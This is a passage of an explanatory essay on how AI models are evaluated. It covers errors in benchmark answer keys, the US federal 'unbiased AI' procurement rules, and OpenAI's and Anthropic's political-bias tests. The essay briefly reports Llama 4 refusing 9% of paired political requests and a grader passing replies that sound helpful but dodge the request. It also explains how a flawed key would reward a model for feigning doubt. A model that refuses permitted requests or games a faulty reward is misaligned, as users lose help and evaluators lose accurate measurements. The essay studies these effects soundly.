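This figure differs from the share of wrong answers in SimpleQA because it includes ambiguous questions and leaves out questions that the team kept after correcting their answers. It may also overstate the problem in the full set. When choosing which questions to keep, the team had favoured ones that three leading models all failed, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

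Dropping the 145 questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, from 54.0 to 56.5. Accepting near misses on numerical questions added another 1.9 points. The old grading instructions required every digit to match, so an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was marked wrong because the key has 2,111,578. The new key accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. How close an answer must be can't be looked up in a source, because it depends on what someone needs the answer for.

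Finally, Haas and colleagues kept the 1,000 hardest questions, judging difficulty by the failures of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o and two later Claude models scored 3.5 to 4.4 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original, while every other model's score changed by less than 3 points. The new answer key has fewer errors, but the benchmark probably disadvantages models related to the three used to select its questions.

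Some benchmarks have much worse answer keys. MedCalc tests whether a model can calculate clinical scores from a patient's notes. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an automated auditor flagged 279 of MedCalc's 1,047 test answers (26.6%) as likely errors. Physicians reviewed seven cases and agreed with the auditor on all of them. With a sample that small, an auditor that was right only 65% of the time would still have a 5% chance of seven agreements in a row, but even then about 17% of the key would be wrong. Some questions couldn't be answered from the notes, but the key gave an answer anyway, so a model that replied "not available" was marked wrong.

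Such errors spread because developers build new benchmarks out of old ones. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for them with a method from educational testing that compares how test-takers of differing ability do on each question. If strong models miss a question more often than weak ones, its listed answer is suspect. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% had a wrong listed answer or were a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. Tests of practical work have similar problems. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 tasks. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12 defects. Some made a task unsolvable, and others caused the scoring program to reject correct solutions.

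### What a 5% error rate does

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them. The table compares three hypothetical models. The last column gives each model's average score per question under the scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right in fact | Right by the key | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1,000 | 950 | 0.50 |
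| Gives the key's 50 false answers | 950 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Makes 50 mistakes on other questions | 950 | 900 | 0.00 |

If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that is always right scores 95%. A second model might repeat the key's mistakes, perhaps because it learned from the same web pages as the people who wrote the key. If it gets everything else right, it scores 100%. A third model that gets a different 5% of the questions wrong scores 90%. The second and third models are equally accurate, but their measured accuracy differs by 10 points.

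Penalties for wrong answers make the distortion worse. At a penalty of L = 9, the perfect model loses half its possible score, and at any penalty above 19 it would score higher by never answering. A penalty of 19 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 95%, so a developer can't use this key to test whether a model behaves well when users need more than 95% certainty.

The key also distorts confidence calibration. If the perfect model states 100% confidence, its true expected calibration error (ECE) is zero but its measured ECE is 0.05. As with the faulty checker described earlier, a Brier reward would push it towards 95% confidence, where its measured ECE is zero but its true ECE is 0.05. The harm is greater if the key's errors are concentrated in one subject. If all 50 are among 200 questions about minor painters, the model gets the highest reward by stating 75% confidence on painters and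 100% on everything else, so it would learn to express doubt on questions it always answers correctly.

### Facts that change and sources that conflict

Benchmark designers usually avoid questions whose answers can change. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) accepts only questions that have a static answer, such as what the capital of France is, or that contain a date, such as who was US president in 1995.

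Adding a date to a question keeps its answer correct when the world changes, but not when experts change their minds. In 1975 most doctors would have blamed stomach ulcers on stress or excess acid. Researchers showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes most of them, so a 1975 answer key that reflected medical opinion was already wrong when it was written. The question has a permanent answer only if it asks what most doctors believed in 1975.

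Static questions also can't show whether a model is up to date. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, analysed 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 closely fought races in the US midterm elections. The products gave about ten citations per answer but still gave voters inaccurate and outdated information about voting and candidates, so access to current web pages evidently doesn't ensure an up-to-date answer. Accuracy differed substantially between products, and there were significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish.

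Conflicting sources are harder to handle than dates. Haas and colleagues removed the questions where they found sources in conflict, which makes the scores more reliable but leaves out the questions where a model should mention a disagreement. Under their grading rules, a reply that gives two possible answers without choosing one counts as not attempted. This stops a model from earning points by listing guesses, but it denies credit to a reply that correctly says the sources conflict.

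A developer who wants a model to report the state of the evidence needs a different kind of answer key. Suppose two museum catalogues say that a painter was born in 1896 and an encyclopedia says 1897. The key could record both dates, their sources and when someone last checked them. Training could then reward replies that give the better-supported date, mention the other one and don't claim certainty. The question about the evidence has a settled answer, as does the question of how many adults believe the knuckle myth.

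The calibration rewards described earlier can't determine which answer is correct, because calculating them requires knowing whether the model's answer was right. Counting the sources that agree is also a crude guide, because ten websites may have copied the same mistake, so someone has to decide which sources to trust.

### The US order on AI for federal agencies

The US government has its own definition of truthfulness for the language models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles.

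The first is "truth-seeking". A model must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". It must also prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

The second is "ideological neutrality". Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lets vendors meet this requirement by disclosing information such as the standing instructions they give the model.

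#### The government's reasons

The order mainly argues that a model with a built-in social agenda gives less accurate answers and that the government shouldn't pay for one, though it accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. At the signing, Trump said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

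The order gives three examples of the problem without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but agreed to do so for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

A truthfulness rule fits only the first example, which is a factual error that anyone can check against the historical record. The second is unequal treatment, which a tester can detect by comparing two requests. The third is a moral judgement that most people would reject, but no one can use an answer key to show that it is false.

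The order also treats "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of an ideology. Researchers study discrimination empirically, for instance by sending employers matching applications under different names. The order therefore takes a side in the dispute over whether a model that uses these concepts is reporting evidence or promoting a dogma.

#### What vendors must show

The purchasing rules followed on 11 December 2025 in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget. It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

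- its acceptable use policy;
- a summary document about the model, the system or the training data;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it. It might ask how training affected factual accuracy, which instructions the model receives for questions with contradictory evidence, what the vendor changed to comply with foreign regulations, and how the model scored on bias and accuracy tests. The memo discourages agencies from demanding a model's parameters. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract, and under the order it must also pay for the model's removal.

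The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for its own purchases. The memo runs until 11 December 2027 unless the budget office changes that date.

#### Objections

Critics disagree about whether the policy is too strong or too weak. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025) describes an incentive for companies to censor their chatbots and compares the order with China's state-driven approach. The worry is that a company with federal customers will guess what officials consider ideological and train its model to avoid it for all users. Lawfare objects that vendors assess themselves and have too much freedom over what to disclose, and that existing contracts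 get a "free pass". "Free pass" is a little strong, since the memo tells agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

The December memo addresses part of the first objection. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the memo bans no particular model and mainly requires information. A procurement specialist in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) called it "refreshing" because it helps officials ask vendors harder questions.

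Both objections still apply because neither the order nor the memo sets out a method for establishing that an answer is true or neutral. A vendor can offer as evidence its own scores on benchmarks that may contain errors, and an official who dislikes an answer has no fixed standard to apply. The least controversial requirement is to admit uncertainty, which researchers also want from a well-calibrated model.

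### Checkable questions and mixed ones

"What was the US federal minimum wage in 1995?" has a checkable answer, $4.25 an hour. "Does raising the minimum wage do more harm than good?" depends on both facts and values. Suppose everyone agreed that a certain rise would give a million workers an extra $2,000 a year and put 20,000 others out of work. Two people could accept both figures and still disagree, because they weigh a lost job against a pay rise differently. Economists also dispute the figures, so a good reply gives the range of estimates and then explains what the choice depends on.

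An answer key suits the first question and the factual parts of the second. If a developer wrote a key for all of the second question, the model would learn the developer's values as though they were facts. Even-handedness is a better test for the part that depends on values, but a bad test for the first question, because a model shouldn't argue equally well for $4.25 and $6.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for political bias

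In autumn 2025, OpenAI published automated tests in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, and Anthropic did the same in *Measuring political bias in Claude*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs, on 150 topics |
| What the grader judges | Each reply against written rules | Two replies to opposite requests |
| Main grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
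| Score | 0 to 1, lower is better | 0 to 100%, higher is better |

OpenAI tests its models for political bias by asking about each topic in five ways, from an angry liberal version to an angry conservative one. On immigration, the angry liberal prompt calls border policy racist and the angry conservative prompt calls migration an invasion. The grader checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Bias was greatest on the emotional prompts, and angry liberal prompts raised it more than angry conservative ones.

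OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT replies have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, policy or social issues. If the share is similar for ChatGPT, signs of bias would still be rare, appearing in fewer than about one in 600 political replies.

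Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests, such as one for an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy and another for the Republicans'. A pair is even-handed if the two replies are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often (46%), and Llama 4 refused requests most often (9%).

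The lower scores should be read with some caution, partly because Anthropic ran its own models with their standing instructions, which ask for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 without any. Llama's score also depended the most on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but avoided the request. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. This doesn't show that the models are better judges than people, because they may agree by making the same mistakes.

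When a test compares pairs, nobody has to write the correct answer to a political question. But a model would pass if it argued equally well for a true claim and a false one, so the method works only for topics on which both sides deserve a hearing. OpenAI's rules can catch slant in a single reply, but they depend more on the company's idea of objectivity. The federal memo lists prompt pairs as an example of a bias test, so a vendor could use a method like Anthropic's to show that it complies.

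*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 all scored 99% on Anthropic's own evaluation in October 2026. In the site's own test, an outside judge found Sonnet and Haiku even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 prompt pairs, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish 99% from 95%.

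### Why outside tests disagree

Independent tests of the same companies' models have reached very different conclusions. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) found that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, while Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) reviewed 148,000 texts on Swedish politics and found that those written by GPT were mostly neutral. Only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender.

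The question's format explains some of the disagreement. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which models were told to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races, without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

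*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) supports that reply. Just before the midterms, 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts election questions, with the memory of past conversations switched on and off. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate.

The project did find a subtler slant when memory was on. Answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, mainly through what they emphasised. The effect is small and the analysis preliminary, but tests that ask single questions of a model with no memory of the user can't detect it.
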